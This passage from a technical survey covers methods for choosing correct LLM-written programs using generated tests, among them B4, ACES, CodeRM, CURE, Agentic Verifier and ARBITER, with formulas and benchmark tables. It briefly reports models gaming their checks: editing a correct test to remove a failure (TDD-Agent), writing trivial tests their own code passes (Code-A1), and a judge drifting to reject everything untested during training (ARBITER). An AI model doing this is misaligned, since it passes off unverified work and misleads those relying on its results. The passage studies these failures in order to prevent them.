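P(division | matrix) ∝ P(matrix | division) · P(division).

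Their model closely resembles the example at the start of this section. A program is correct with probability θₓ and a test with probability θᵧ. An incorrect program passes a correct test with probability θ₁ and a wrong test with probability θ₀. Correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one, so their rows in the matrix are identical. The model also assumes that programs and tests are independent samples, and that each result depends only on whether that program and that test are correct.

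100 programs and 100 tests can be divided into correct and incorrect in 2²⁰⁰ ways, but most of these divisions contradict the matrix. If the correct programs have identical rows, they must all be in the same CodeT group, and the correct tests must be the ones this group passes. B4 treats programs with identical rows alike, so it only has to compare one division per group.

The four probabilities are unknown, so B4 averages over their possible values. Suppose a group has nₓ of the N programs and passes nᵧ of the M tests. If this group is correct, then all other programs are incorrect. Let n₁ be the number of times they pass one of the group's nᵧ tests, out of m₁ attempts, and n₀ the number of times they pass one of the remaining tests, out of m₀ attempts. The group's score is

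B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) · B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) · B(nᵧ + α, M − nᵧ + 1),

where B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The first factor, for example, is the probability of the observed results on the group's tests, averaged over all values of θ₁ from 0 to 1.

The settings α and β set B4's prior assumptions. A large α favours groups with many programs and many passed tests, as CodeT does. With a large β, B4 assumes that incorrect programs rarely pass wrong tests, since both would need to contain the same mistake. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured θ₀ on HumanEval and found it close to zero for most problems, while θ₁ varied widely. B4's score gets closer to the true optimum as its assumptions become more accurate.

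With α = β = 10, B4 scores the correct group in the first example about 2,300 times higher than E. In the example with the shared misreading, it scores the incorrect group about 4,200 times higher than the correct one. The correct group scores low because its being correct would mean that three incorrect programs had all passed both wrong tests, which β makes very improbable. CodeT scored the incorrect group only twice as high. The Bayesian method thus separates the groups by a much wider margin than CodeT in both examples.

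Chen, Hong and colleagues also worked out when the simpler rules fail. Counting passed tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but more incorrect programs make it worse, because each one might pass many tests by luck. CodeT improves with more programs if correct ones are common enough. As the sample grows, its choice depends on each group's share of the programs multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. In the misreading example, these products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the correct group and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the incorrect one, so sampling more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose the incorrect group.

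The next table shows how often each method's choice was correct on hard problems, those for which between 0 and 50% of the sampled programs were correct. B4 uses β = 10⁵ and α = 10³. Codex is code-davinci-002, and CodeGen is an open model with 16 billion parameters.

| Problems | Model | Random choice | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | CodeGen | 13.0% | 11.1% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
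| HumanEval | Codex | 19.2% | 43.2% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| MBPP | Codex | 23.9% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| APPS introductory | Codex | 17.6% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 47.6% |
| APPS interview | Codex | 11.2% | 22.4% | 30.6% | 35.5% |
| APPS competition | Codex | 7.0% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 24.0% |

Choosing the program that passed the most of CodeGen's tests was worse than choosing at random. B4 beat CodeT in every row, but its advantage depends somewhat on the settings. With β = 10⁴, it did slightly worse than CodeT on the hard HumanEval problems with Codex (52.9%). Chen, Hong and colleagues leave tuning on separate data to future work, so gains on new problems could be smaller.

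### ACES and the value of each test

CodeT gives every test the same weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, estimate how useful each test is. They define a test's discriminative power as

δ = P(a correct program passes) − P(an incorrect program passes).

A test that every program passes has δ = 0 and is useless for choosing between them, even if its expected output is right. A test with negative δ is misleading.

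Computing δ directly requires knowing which programs are correct, so ACES uses the other tests as a substitute for that knowledge. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by how many of the others they pass, and computes the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program that passes the held-out test ranks above a randomly chosen one that fails it, with ties counting as half.

In the first five-program example, the wrong test is [9, 9, 1] → 9. C and E pass it, and A, B and D fail it. Of the other four tests, A and B each pass all four, D and E each pass two, and C passes one. Pairing each program that passes the wrong test with each program that fails it gives six pairs. In five of them, the program that passes the wrong test passes fewer of the other tests, and in the sixth (E against D) the two programs tie, so the AUC is 0.5/6, or about 0.08. ACES gives this test no weight.

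The method works because of an identity that Sun and colleagues prove. For test j,

E[AUCⱼ] − ½ = [π(1 − π) / pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] · (A₋ⱼ − ½) · δⱼ,

where π is the share of programs that are correct, pⱼ is the share that pass test j, and A₋ⱼ is the probability that the other tests rank a correct program above an incorrect one. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every test, and A₋ⱼ is nearly so if there are many tests of equal weight. A variant called ACES-C therefore removes the remaining distortion by giving each test the weight

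wⱼ = max(0, AUCⱼ − ½) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

which in expectation is roughly proportional to δⱼ for the tests that are not misleading.

The crucial condition is that A₋ⱼ is above ½, meaning that the other tests are right more often than not about which of two programs is better. Otherwise, the sign flips and the misleading tests get the weight. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues assume that the average δ exceeds 2√(ln 2 / m) for m tests, or about 0.07 for 500 tests. Many tests can be misleading as long as the average exceeds this threshold.

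The shared misreading breaks this assumption. With ten times as many tests of each kind, there are 20 wrong tests that favour the incorrect programs and 10 correct tests that favour the correct ones. Every program passes the remaining 20, so they don't affect the ranking. Each wrong test agrees with the majority and has an AUC of 1, while each of the 10 correct tests has an AUC of 0 and gets no weight.

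A second variant, ACES-O, starts from equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them to maximise the weighted sum of AUCⱼ − ½. Its ranking can improve as the weights change, which lets it recover useful tests that looked bad at first.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
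| Random choice | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| ACES-C | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES-O | 84.2% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

Counting passed tests beat CodeT on HumanEval here but did much worse than CodeT in the B4 experiments. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably wrote better tests than the older models, and counting passes depends mostly on test quality. ACES-O solved only six more of the 164 HumanEval problems than counting passes did, and only two more of the 427 MBPP problems than CodeT did.

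On the 52 MBPP problems where the average δ was zero or negative, ACES-O chose a correct program on 16 and ACES-C on 9. On the 14 problems with the worst tests, no method chose a correct program more than once, because the pass matrix had too little correct information for any weighting to work.

### Whether the errors are independent

All of these methods need errors to be at least partly independent. The classic test of that assumption is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment, published in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

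Programs sampled from one language model are even less likely to be independent. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest problem that GPT-4o solved correctly in about 7% of samples. The most common incorrect behaviour appeared in about 23%, so a vote among the programs would choose the error. Another problem required at least as many black balls as white ones, but a generated program always chose equal numbers. A check that the model wrote separately contained the same mistake and accepted the program.

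The choice of test writer can also change the results considerably. NoTB deals with generated hardware designs, where the counterpart of a test suite is a testbench. On one pool of designs, precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) ranged from 43% to 84% depending on who wrote the testbench.

Dai and colleagues try to make errors more independent by having the model also solve a related problem. If the original task is to square an integer, the inverse task is to list every integer whose square is a given number. If p is a program for the original task and q one for the inverse, then q(p(3)) should contain 3, every number in that list should have the same square, and the lists for different squares should not overlap. A faulty p that doubles its input returns 6 for 3, and a correct q returns an empty list for 6, so the check fails. The fault goes unnoticed only if q mistakenly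 halves its input. The inverse usually needs a different algorithm, so two mistakes are less likely to match exactly.

The tool, Just-tri-it, also handles tasks with several correct answers, which are a problem for the voting methods. It prompts the model for an additional program that lists all valid answers, checks that program against the inverse, and then checks whether each candidate's answer is on the list.

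In tests of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, a program that agreed with an inverse was 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that satisfied a model-written postcondition (a condition on the output), depending on the kind of inverse. Translating the problem into Chinese and comparing the resulting programs helped little, which suggests that the shared errors have little to do with the exact wording.

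The tool can also decline to choose a program. When it did choose, its choice was correct about 7 percentage points more often than under a rule that requires at least half the programs to agree. With GPT-4o, it found correct programs for five problems on which the majority rule declined to choose. However, inversion probably helps more with faulty algorithms than with misread requirements. The inverse of the second-largest task still contains the word "distinct", and a model that overlooks the word once may well overlook it again.

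### Why generated tests are wrong

The example at the start of this section assumed that 80% of tests are correct, which is optimistic for some models. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many generated tests a reference solution passes. When GPT-5 mini wrote each test in one go, 61% were valid on BigCodeBench-Hard, a more difficult version of BigCodeBench, and 70% on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 35% and 38%. If 60% of tests were correct in the opening example, the probability that a failed test is wrong would be 0.80, and the probability that the program is incorrect would be only 0.44.

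Taherkhani and colleagues sampled 100 invalid tests to find out what was wrong with them. Two graduate students classified the tests separately, agreeing on 79%, and a third settled the disagreements.

| Reason the test was invalid | Share |
|---|---|
| It expected behaviour that the specification did not request | 28% |
| It used a wrong function or called one wrongly | 19% |
| It misunderstood what the function should do | 15% |
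| It misread an edge case | 12% |
| The description was ambiguous or incomplete | 12% |
| Its input broke a stated constraint | 7% |
| It expected the wrong output format | 7% |

A test may check for behaviour nobody requested, such as sorting a list in place when the description only asks the function to return a sorted list. A correct program can easily fail such a test. A test that calls a nonexistent function is easier to detect because it should fail on every program. When the description is ambiguous, voting can only reveal which reading is more popular.

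ConVerTest, a method for producing better tests, separates the choice of input from the expected output. The model first writes the set-up and the function call, then completes each test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. The model also writes several programs and revises each by answering questions about its possible faults. ConVerTest groups the programs as CodeT does, but takes the square root of the number of programs in each group, so that large groups have less of an advantage. It then keeps only the tests that the winning program passes.

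Voting on the completions raised the share of valid tests to 72% for GPT-5 mini on BigCodeBench-Hard and 51% for Gemma. The final filter raised these shares to 86% and 90%. Across the three models and two benchmarks, 84% to 91% of the tests left after filtering were valid, and the filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. The tests still detected small faults planted in correct code about as well as before, losing at most 2 percentage points.

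These results are encouraging, but the filtered suite cannot reveal a fault in the winning program, because that program passes every remaining test by construction. In the example with the shared misreading, the winner ignores "distinct", and the filter deletes [9, 9, 1] → 1, the only test that would expose the error. The square root does not prevent this, since 4 × √3 is still larger than 3 × √2. The filtered tests are therefore more useful for judging a new program than for confirming the program used to select them.

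### When to trust a failure

Letting the model review its own test takes less computation. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes tests before it writes the code. After a failure, the model is prompted to look for the cause, and it may revise either the code or the test. After a success, it is prompted to consider strengthening the tests. The model can therefore repair a bad test, but it can also remove a failure by changing a correct one. Even strong models often picked the wrong test in Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, so a model's judgment of a test also needs checking. Some systems for whole repositories separate the test writer from the model that repairs the code.

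*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches between a Java method and its documentation, and uses newly generated code to check its tests. It writes the tests from the documentation and runs them on the existing code. If any test fails, it generates a new version of the method from the documentation and runs all the tests on that version. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse. A change from pass to fail suggests that the new code is faulty, so it can't be used to confirm the tests.

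One method in Apache's commons-lang library checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation wrongly described the comparison as case-insensitive. A test based on that description would check that "HELLO World!" begins with "hell". It would fail on the existing code and pass on code written from the documentation. If the test writer misunderstood the task and required the text to begin with all of the strings, the test should fail on both versions, and CASCADE would ignore it.

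In the opening example, a program that failed a test had a 0.58 probability of being incorrect. That probability rises to 0.90 if a new program, also correct with probability 0.70, passes the same test. Requiring this second result misses some faults, since only 40% of failures meet the condition, and these include 62% of the failures of incorrect programs.

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE with GPT-4.1 mini on 71 methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, along with the corrected versions. Its precision was 88% (about 17 reports, of which 15 were right), but it found only 21% of the mismatches. When the same model only read the code and documentation, its precision was between 53% and 59%. With nine consistent methods for every inconsistent one, CASCADE's precision dropped to 39%, although some of the added methods may contain mismatches that their developers never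 noticed. CASCADE also found 13 previously unknown mismatches in open-source projects, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

The rule offers limited protection against a shared misreading. Suppose a correct program returns 3 for [5, 5, 3], but the test expects 5 and the fresh program returns 5, so the failure appears confirmed. One correct test, such as [9, 9, 1] → 1, would prevent the false report because the old program passes it and the fresh one fails. If every test contains the misreading, the results will not reveal it. Using another model to write the fresh program should lower that risk, but Dai and colleagues note that different models make correlated errors.

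## Training a model to write tests: UTGen, CodeRM and Agentic Verifier

CodeT and its successors take the tests a model writes and work out which to trust. Developers can also train a model to write better tests. Training requires correct programs or official tests to check whether the generated tests are right, but the trained model works without them.

### Hard inputs and correct outputs

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, found that models struggle to both choose an input that exposes a fault and state the correct output for it. In one of their examples, a function must return the next palindrome above a given number, and a faulty version works only for multiples of 10. The correct output for 120 is easy to find, but the faulty version also returns 121, so this test misses the fault. The input 123 exposes it, but the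 test writer must then work out that the correct output is 131.

The UTGen paper measures the problem on 170 faulty programs that small models wrote for MBPP tasks. Each program passes between 50% and 95% of the official tests, so the faults are subtle. The test writer received either the task description alone, or the description plus the faulty program and an instruction to make it fail. Models trained with UTGen, the paper's training method, also see the faulty program.

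| Test writer | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description only | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sees the program | 40% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with UTGen | 42% | 58% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, description only | 25% | 47% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, sees the program | 52% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with UTGen | 56% | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, sees the program | 55% | 60% | 33% |

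When shown the program, the untrained 7B model found better inputs but got more of the outputs wrong, so the share of useful tests hardly changed. The 32B model avoided this trade-off on this set, but its output accuracy fell by about 15 points on two easier sets of faulty programs. GPT-4o, a much larger model, wrote a useful test only a third of the time.

### Learning from planted faults

UTGen makes its training data from about 48,000 Python problems that come with solutions.

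1. The model in training rewrites each solution into two faulty versions.
2. It makes five attempts to find an input that exposes each fault. UTGen keeps an input only if the solution and the faulty version give different outputs.
3. The solution's output becomes the expected output.
4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is correct.

The model then learns to take the description and the faulty program and produce the input, the explanation and the expected output. The explanations give it practice in working out the output step by step, which it must do when there is no correct solution to run.

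A fault that a model inserts on purpose may be easier to find than one it makes by accident. *ATGen* (2025) therefore uses a second model to look for faulty programs that pass the test writer's current test but fail the official tests, so the faults get harder to expose as the test writer improves.

### Debugging with tests that may be wrong

Even after training, about 40% of the expected outputs in the table were wrong. UTDebug, the debugging loop that Prasad and colleagues built around UTGen, has two safeguards against these errors. First, the model works out the expected output for each input eight times, and UTDebug keeps the most common answer, or discards the test if that answer appears fewer than four times. Second, UTDebug collects three tests and shows the model one that the program fails, but accepts the repaired program only if it passes more of the three tests than the old one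 did. It repeats this for up to three rounds and stops early if the program passes every test.

With Qwen2.5 7B, this loop repaired 29% of the 170 programs using UTGen's tests, 24% using tests the untrained model wrote after seeing the program, and 17% using tests written from the description alone. It repaired 16% when the model only criticised the code, without tests. Poor tests can be worse than none, since Qwen2.5 32B repaired 33% without tests but only 23% with tests written from the description. This is presumably because many faulty programs passed all three tests, which ended the loop.

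Voting on the output mattered more than checking the repairs. On a larger set of 325 faulty programs, the 7B model with UTGen repaired 38%, compared with 34% without the check on repairs and 26% without the vote. The model repaired 31% when it used tests written from the description, also without the vote, so UTGen's harder inputs were a disadvantage until the vote corrected some of their outputs.

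Prasad and colleagues also used the tests to judge programs. They sampled ten candidates per problem, generated three tests aimed at each, pooled all the tests and chose the candidate that passed the most. Pooling makes the scores comparable because every candidate runs the same tests. With Qwen2.5 7B, the chosen program was correct on 88.0% of 158 HumanEval+ problems. Choosing with a Skywork reward model, which doesn't run code, gave 83.5%, or seven fewer problems, and a single sample gave 81.6%.

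### CodeRM and the number of tests

A judge can also compensate for unreliable tests by writing more of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, studied how far this works. In a pilot on HumanEval+, they sampled 200 programs and 100 tests per problem and chose the program that passed the most tests. Each test contained several cases, and a program had to pass every case to pass the test.

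Accuracy generally rose with the number of tests. With GPT-4o as the test writer, the gain was about 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 points for those by the stronger Llama3-70B. Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse than Llama3.1-70B's when each model wrote one, but about as good when each wrote 100. Ma and colleagues suspect that Gemma caught up because its tests were more varied.

Writing 100 tests with a large model takes a lot of compute, so Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter test writer, CodeRM-8B. Llama3.1-70B wrote the training tests for problems with known solutions. When a solution failed a test, they gave the result to the 70B model, which corrected the test. They then removed tests that incorrect programs from a weaker model had passed. This filter increased the benefit of training from 1.7 to 3.0 points on MBPP+.

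CodeRM-8B's tests raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%, compared with 65.3% for CodeT using tests by Llama3.1-70B. They raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.0% to 86.4%. These gains are about as large as those from Llama3.1-70B's tests under the same selection rule. On the harder LiveCodeBench, Llama3-8B improved only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

Combining tests mainly reduced false rejections. Of the programs that a single CodeRM-8B test rejected, 39% were correct, and this share fell to 23% with 100 tests. But the share of accepted programs that were incorrect rose from 11% to 16%.

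CodeRM's training may also teach the test writer to copy the behaviour of the program it is given with the problem. In training, that program was always the known solution, so a test that copied its behaviour would have been correct. In one training example, the test even calculates its expected result with the same formula as the program. UTGen trains on faulty programs, where copying gives the wrong answer.

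### When more tests stop helping

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition for more tests to help. They model the pass matrix as B4 does. If p is the share of tests that are correct, and an incorrect program passes a correct test with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, then a correct program's average lead over it per test is

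μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive, the correct program passes more of the m independent tests than the incorrect one with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the incorrect program more likely to score higher.

Suppose 80% of tests are correct, and the incorrect program passes half of the correct tests and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then μ = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. The bound needs 166 tests to guarantee a 95% chance that the correct program scores higher, but it is very cautious. A direct calculation gives 96% with eight tests. In the earlier example where the model overlooked "distinct", 60% of the tests were correct, and the incorrect programs passed two thirds of those and all of the wrong ones. That gives μ = 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, so a hundred more tests of the same kind would make an incorrect program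 more likely to score higher.

More tests also bring little on easy problems, where most candidates are correct anyway. In the CodeRM pilot, the gains were largest on the hardest problems, so Ma and colleagues tried giving those problems a larger share of a fixed budget. A small classifier reads the language model's internal state and predicts λ, the share of its programs for the problem that will be correct. A budget of b units is then worth

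q = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵇ,

and each further unit goes to the problem where q would increase most. With 12 units for two problems, one with λ = 0.5 and the other with λ = 0.1, the easier problem gets 4 and the harder one 8.

The gain was at most about half a point on MBPP+ and smaller on HumanEval+, where even using the true values of λ helped only modestly. The formula is probably the reason, as Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge. It gives the chance that at least one of b programs is correct, but the budget is allocated to tests, which cannot make any candidate correct.

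### Voting on outputs

In competitive programming, working out the expected output for an interesting input is often as hard as solving the problem. Three of CodeRM's developers, now working with Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore dropped expected outputs altogether. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, run every candidate on the same inputs and compare the results. For each input, every candidate in the largest group with the same output gets a vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If vᵢⱼ is the number of candidates that give the same output as candidate i on input j, then candidate i's score is

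sᵢ = Σⱼ 1[vᵢⱼ = maxₜ vₜⱼ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. CodeT also rewards agreement, but it groups programs by the tests they pass.

Of the five programs in the first CodeT example, A and B are correct and the other three each have a fault.

| Program | [5, 5, 3] | [7] | [4, 4] | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | None | None | 3 |
| B | 3 | None | None | 3 |
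| C | 5 | crash | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | crash | crash | 1 |
| E | 5 | None | 4 | 2 |

On [4, 4], two groups of two programs tie, so A, B, C and E each get a vote. A and B win without anyone stating an expected output. As written, the formula also counts crashes as matching outputs, so if most programs crashed on an input, they would get the vote for it.

### Random inputs and official ones

The method depends on finding inputs for which the candidate programs return different outputs. An input such as [1, 2, 3], on which all five programs return 2, adds one vote to each program and leaves their ranking unchanged. Random inputs often have the same problem. If a generator draws ten numbers between 1 and a billion, only about one list in 22 million contains a repeat, so random testing would almost never reveal that a program mishandles repeats.

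Ma and colleagues measured the effect using 64 programs that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote for each problem. A language model also wrote eight input generators, each of which produced eight random inputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting on these 64 random inputs chose a correct program less often than voting on 16 inputs from the official tests. The official inputs came without their outputs, so the difference is due to the inputs alone. Official inputs also did better on LiveCodeBench and OJBench, a set of hard contest problems.

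### Training an agent to find the difference

Agentic Verifier is a model trained to find such inputs. It receives a problem and two candidate programs, and can run Python or C++ code over several turns to study how the programs behave. It then writes a short program that generates one input. A separate program, also written by a language model, checks whether that input is legal.

For training, Ma and colleagues collected pairs of programs that give different outputs on at least one known test, so every pair has a solution to find. A model with 235 billion parameters worked on these pairs, and they kept about 60,000 of its successful traces, each a full record of the code it ran, the results and the final generator. A 30-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the traces and then practised by reinforcement learning on 10,000 difficult cases, with this reward:

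- −1 if the input is illegal or there is no generator
- 0 if both programs give the same output
- 1 if their outputs differ

The reward depends on the checking program but not on which program is correct. If the checking program accepts an illegal input, that input can earn full reward.

The next table shows how often the chosen program was correct when Qwen3-30B wrote 64 candidates per problem. Methods that use tests or inputs had up to 512 of them per problem. The CodeRM column uses CodeRM's selection rule, but with tests written by Qwen3-30B rather than CodeRM-8B.

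| Benchmark | Problems | Random choice | CodeRM | Random inputs | Agentic Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 62.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 66.2% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 232 | 28.9% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 16.6% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 64 | 33.2% | 42.3% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

Agentic Verifier came first on all five benchmarks, and did so again when the 235-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates. Its largest gain over random choice, 13.2 points, is on the CodeForces set, but that set has only 64 problems, and Ma and colleagues generated its reference tests themselves. Targeted inputs helped most on difficult problems. With Qwen3-30B's candidates, accuracy on OJBench's hard problems was 20.7% with targeted inputs and 11.9% with random ones. Random inputs did slightly better on the medium problems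 (82.7% against 80.0%).

Agentic Verifier also uses much more compute than a random generator to produce the same number of inputs. It needs a whole session of reasoning and code execution for each input, whereas one random generator can produce many inputs with almost no compute.

The training made a clear difference. With 64 inputs, a 235-billion-parameter model used as the verifier without this training reached 79.5% on LiveCodeBench and 43.2% on OJBench. The trained model, less than a seventh of its size, reached 82.4% and 47.3%. The section on ARBITER compares several of these selectors again.

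### What a disagreement leaves open

A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which of them is right. The vote settles this by majority, so, as with CodeT, a mistake shared by the largest group can win. In the earlier example of a shared misreading, the three programs that overlook "distinct" agree on [5, 5, 3] and [4, 4] and win the vote. Inputs that better separate the programs make this worse, because all five would have tied on [1, 2, 3].

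In one case from Ma and colleagues, Agentic Verifier found an input on which two programs disagreed, although both had passed all the official tests. The task is to remove neighbouring pairs from a list of numbers, adding the difference between the two numbers to the score each time, and to find the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program returned 159 and the other 167. The highest possible total is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 (21 + 61 + 77). The other program had paired numbers that could never become neighbours, an error the official tests had missed. Agentic Verifier found the input, but someone had to analyse the problem to decide which answer was right.

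### Training the coder and the test writer together

A model that writes both programs and tests could learn both skills at once, using the output of each to train the other. But its programs and tests could come to share the same mistake and be rewarded for agreeing. CURE, which Wang and colleagues developed along with their formula for μ, prevents this by using official tests in training.

For each training problem, CURE has one model write 16 programs and 16 tests, then runs every program on both the generated and the official tests. A program's reward is the number of official tests it passes, so passing the generated tests doesn't increase it.

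The official tests also determine the reward for a generated test, because CURE counts a program as correct only if it passes all of them. If every correct program passes the generated test, the test's reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

With A and B correct and three programs that ignore "distinct", the test [9, 9, 1] → 1 earns 3 because all three fail it. The wrong test [4, 4] → 4 earns −3. The test [1, 2, 3] → 2 is correct but earns 0 because every program passes it. A simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, would have rewarded easy tests like this one. When Wang and colleagues tried it, incorrect programs passed 42% of correct tests and 15% of wrong ones, compared with 37% and 9% under CURE's reward.

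The official tests have to include a list with repeats. Otherwise, all five programs count as correct, every generated test earns 0, and the model gets no training signal about its mistake. Wang and colleagues describe CURE as needing no ground-truth code, but the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that this does not mean it can do without reference supervision.

On a set of 500 CodeForces problems, training raised the share of correct tests by Qwen2.5-14B from 21% to 82%. The share of correct programs rose from 7.3% to 12.1% when the model wrote a single program, and from 12.5% to 25.9% when it wrote 16 and used its own tests to choose the best. On the last measure, Qwen3-4B, a thinking model, improved much less, from 38.5% to 40.2%. In a later experiment, training Qwen2.5-14B with tests from Qwen3-4B worked about as well as training it with official tests.

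CURE's test writer is given only the problem, so it cannot target a particular program. Giving it the code too creates another risk if the same model writes both the programs and the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes how such a model can collude with itself by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass. To prevent this, *Code-A1* trains two separate models with opposing rewards, with the test writer rewarded for exposing faults in the coder's programs.

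*ZeroCoder* (2026) trains without official tests, using only the matrix of results from running generated programs against generated tests. This allows training on problems that have no official tests, but if most of the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem, there is no external check to correct it.

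## Searching for an input that breaks one program: ARBITER

Agentic Verifier looks for an input on which two programs disagree, and a majority vote then decides which is right. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) present ARBITER, a judge that needs only one program. Given a problem and a single candidate of unknown quality, ARBITER must decide whether the candidate is correct and, if not, find an input that makes the candidate fail. Because it doesn't use a majority vote, a mistake shared by most candidates can't decide the result, although ARBITER can still misread the problem.

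ARBITER can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, but it has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. It finishes with a single submission in three parts:

- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or one of five kinds of failure (a wrong answer, too much time, too much memory, a crash, or code that does not compile)
- a diagnosis, which explains the suspected fault in words
- a generator, which is a short Python program that prints one input meant to break the candidate

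A generator is more practical than the input itself, which can be over a megabyte long. ARBITER leaves the generator empty when it accepts a program or reports that the code does not compile.

In training and evaluation, a separate judge runs the generator, checks that the input is legal, and compares the candidate's behaviour with that of a reference solution. ARBITER is never given the result. Its submission doesn't include an expected output, but it still needs a way to identify wrong answers. In two of the three cases that Deng and colleagues describe turn by turn, it compared the candidate with a slow, simple solution of its own, a pseudo-oracle in Davis and Weyuker's sense.

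### One accepted program and one rejected

Both programs below come from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), and both had passed all the official tests.

The first solves a problem called Photoshoot. A grid has up to 500 × 500 cells, and each of up to 30,000 updates raises the value of one cell. After every update, the program must print the largest sum of any K × K square, where K is at most 25. The candidate stores the sum of every square and changes only the sums of squares that contain the updated cell. Because values never fall, the largest sum is either the same as before or one of the sums the candidate has just changed.

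ARBITER accepted this program after four turns. It first worked out which squares an update affects, then compared the candidate with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random tests and found no difference. In the second turn, it calculated that an update changes at most 625 sums, or 18.75 million over the whole input, and built a large input to measure the running time. The problem requires repeated updates to a cell to raise its value, and some in this input did not. ARBITER corrected the input in the third turn and measured a running time of 0.088 seconds, against a limit of 2 seconds. In the last turn, it checked boundary cases, integer sizes, memory use and the input format.

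The second program solves Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples, a counting problem in which up to 200,000 cows each have their own strategy for a game. ARBITER took seven turns on this program.

1. It worked out the geometry behind the solution and confirmed that the program passes the examples in the problem statement.
2. It reviewed the counting steps and began comparing the program with a brute-force solution on random inputs.
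3. It fixed a bug in its own test code, but restarting the program for every test was too slow.
4. It put 2,000 random cases into a single run and found no wrong answers, so it turned to speed.
5. It noticed a loop that runs c² times for a group of c cows with the same strategy. If all 200,000 cows are in one group, the loop runs 40 billion times, and the program exceeded the local time limit.
6. It confirmed on a small example that the correct answer is 0 when all strategies are the same, because every game is a tie.
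7. It submitted the verdict "time limit exceeded" with an explanation and a four-line generator.

The separate judge confirmed that the input is legal and that the program is too slow on it. Random tests would be very unlikely to put all the cows in one group. ARBITER found the suspicious loop by reading the code, then ran the program to confirm that the loop makes it too slow.

### Rewarding the counterexample

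ARBITER started as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs for 6,145 contest problems. Of these programs, 15% were correct and another 40% scored between 76 and 99 points out of 100, which usually means their faults are hard to find.

In one experiment, the reward depended only on whether the model was right to accept or reject a program. A judge that rejects everything is correct on 85% of these programs without testing them, and the model drifted towards that strategy. Its average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

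The final reward therefore gives little for a correct rejection unless ARBITER also breaks the program.

| Step towards a confirmed rejection | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program is incorrect, and ARBITER rejects it | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| ARBITER names the right kind of failure | 0.05 |

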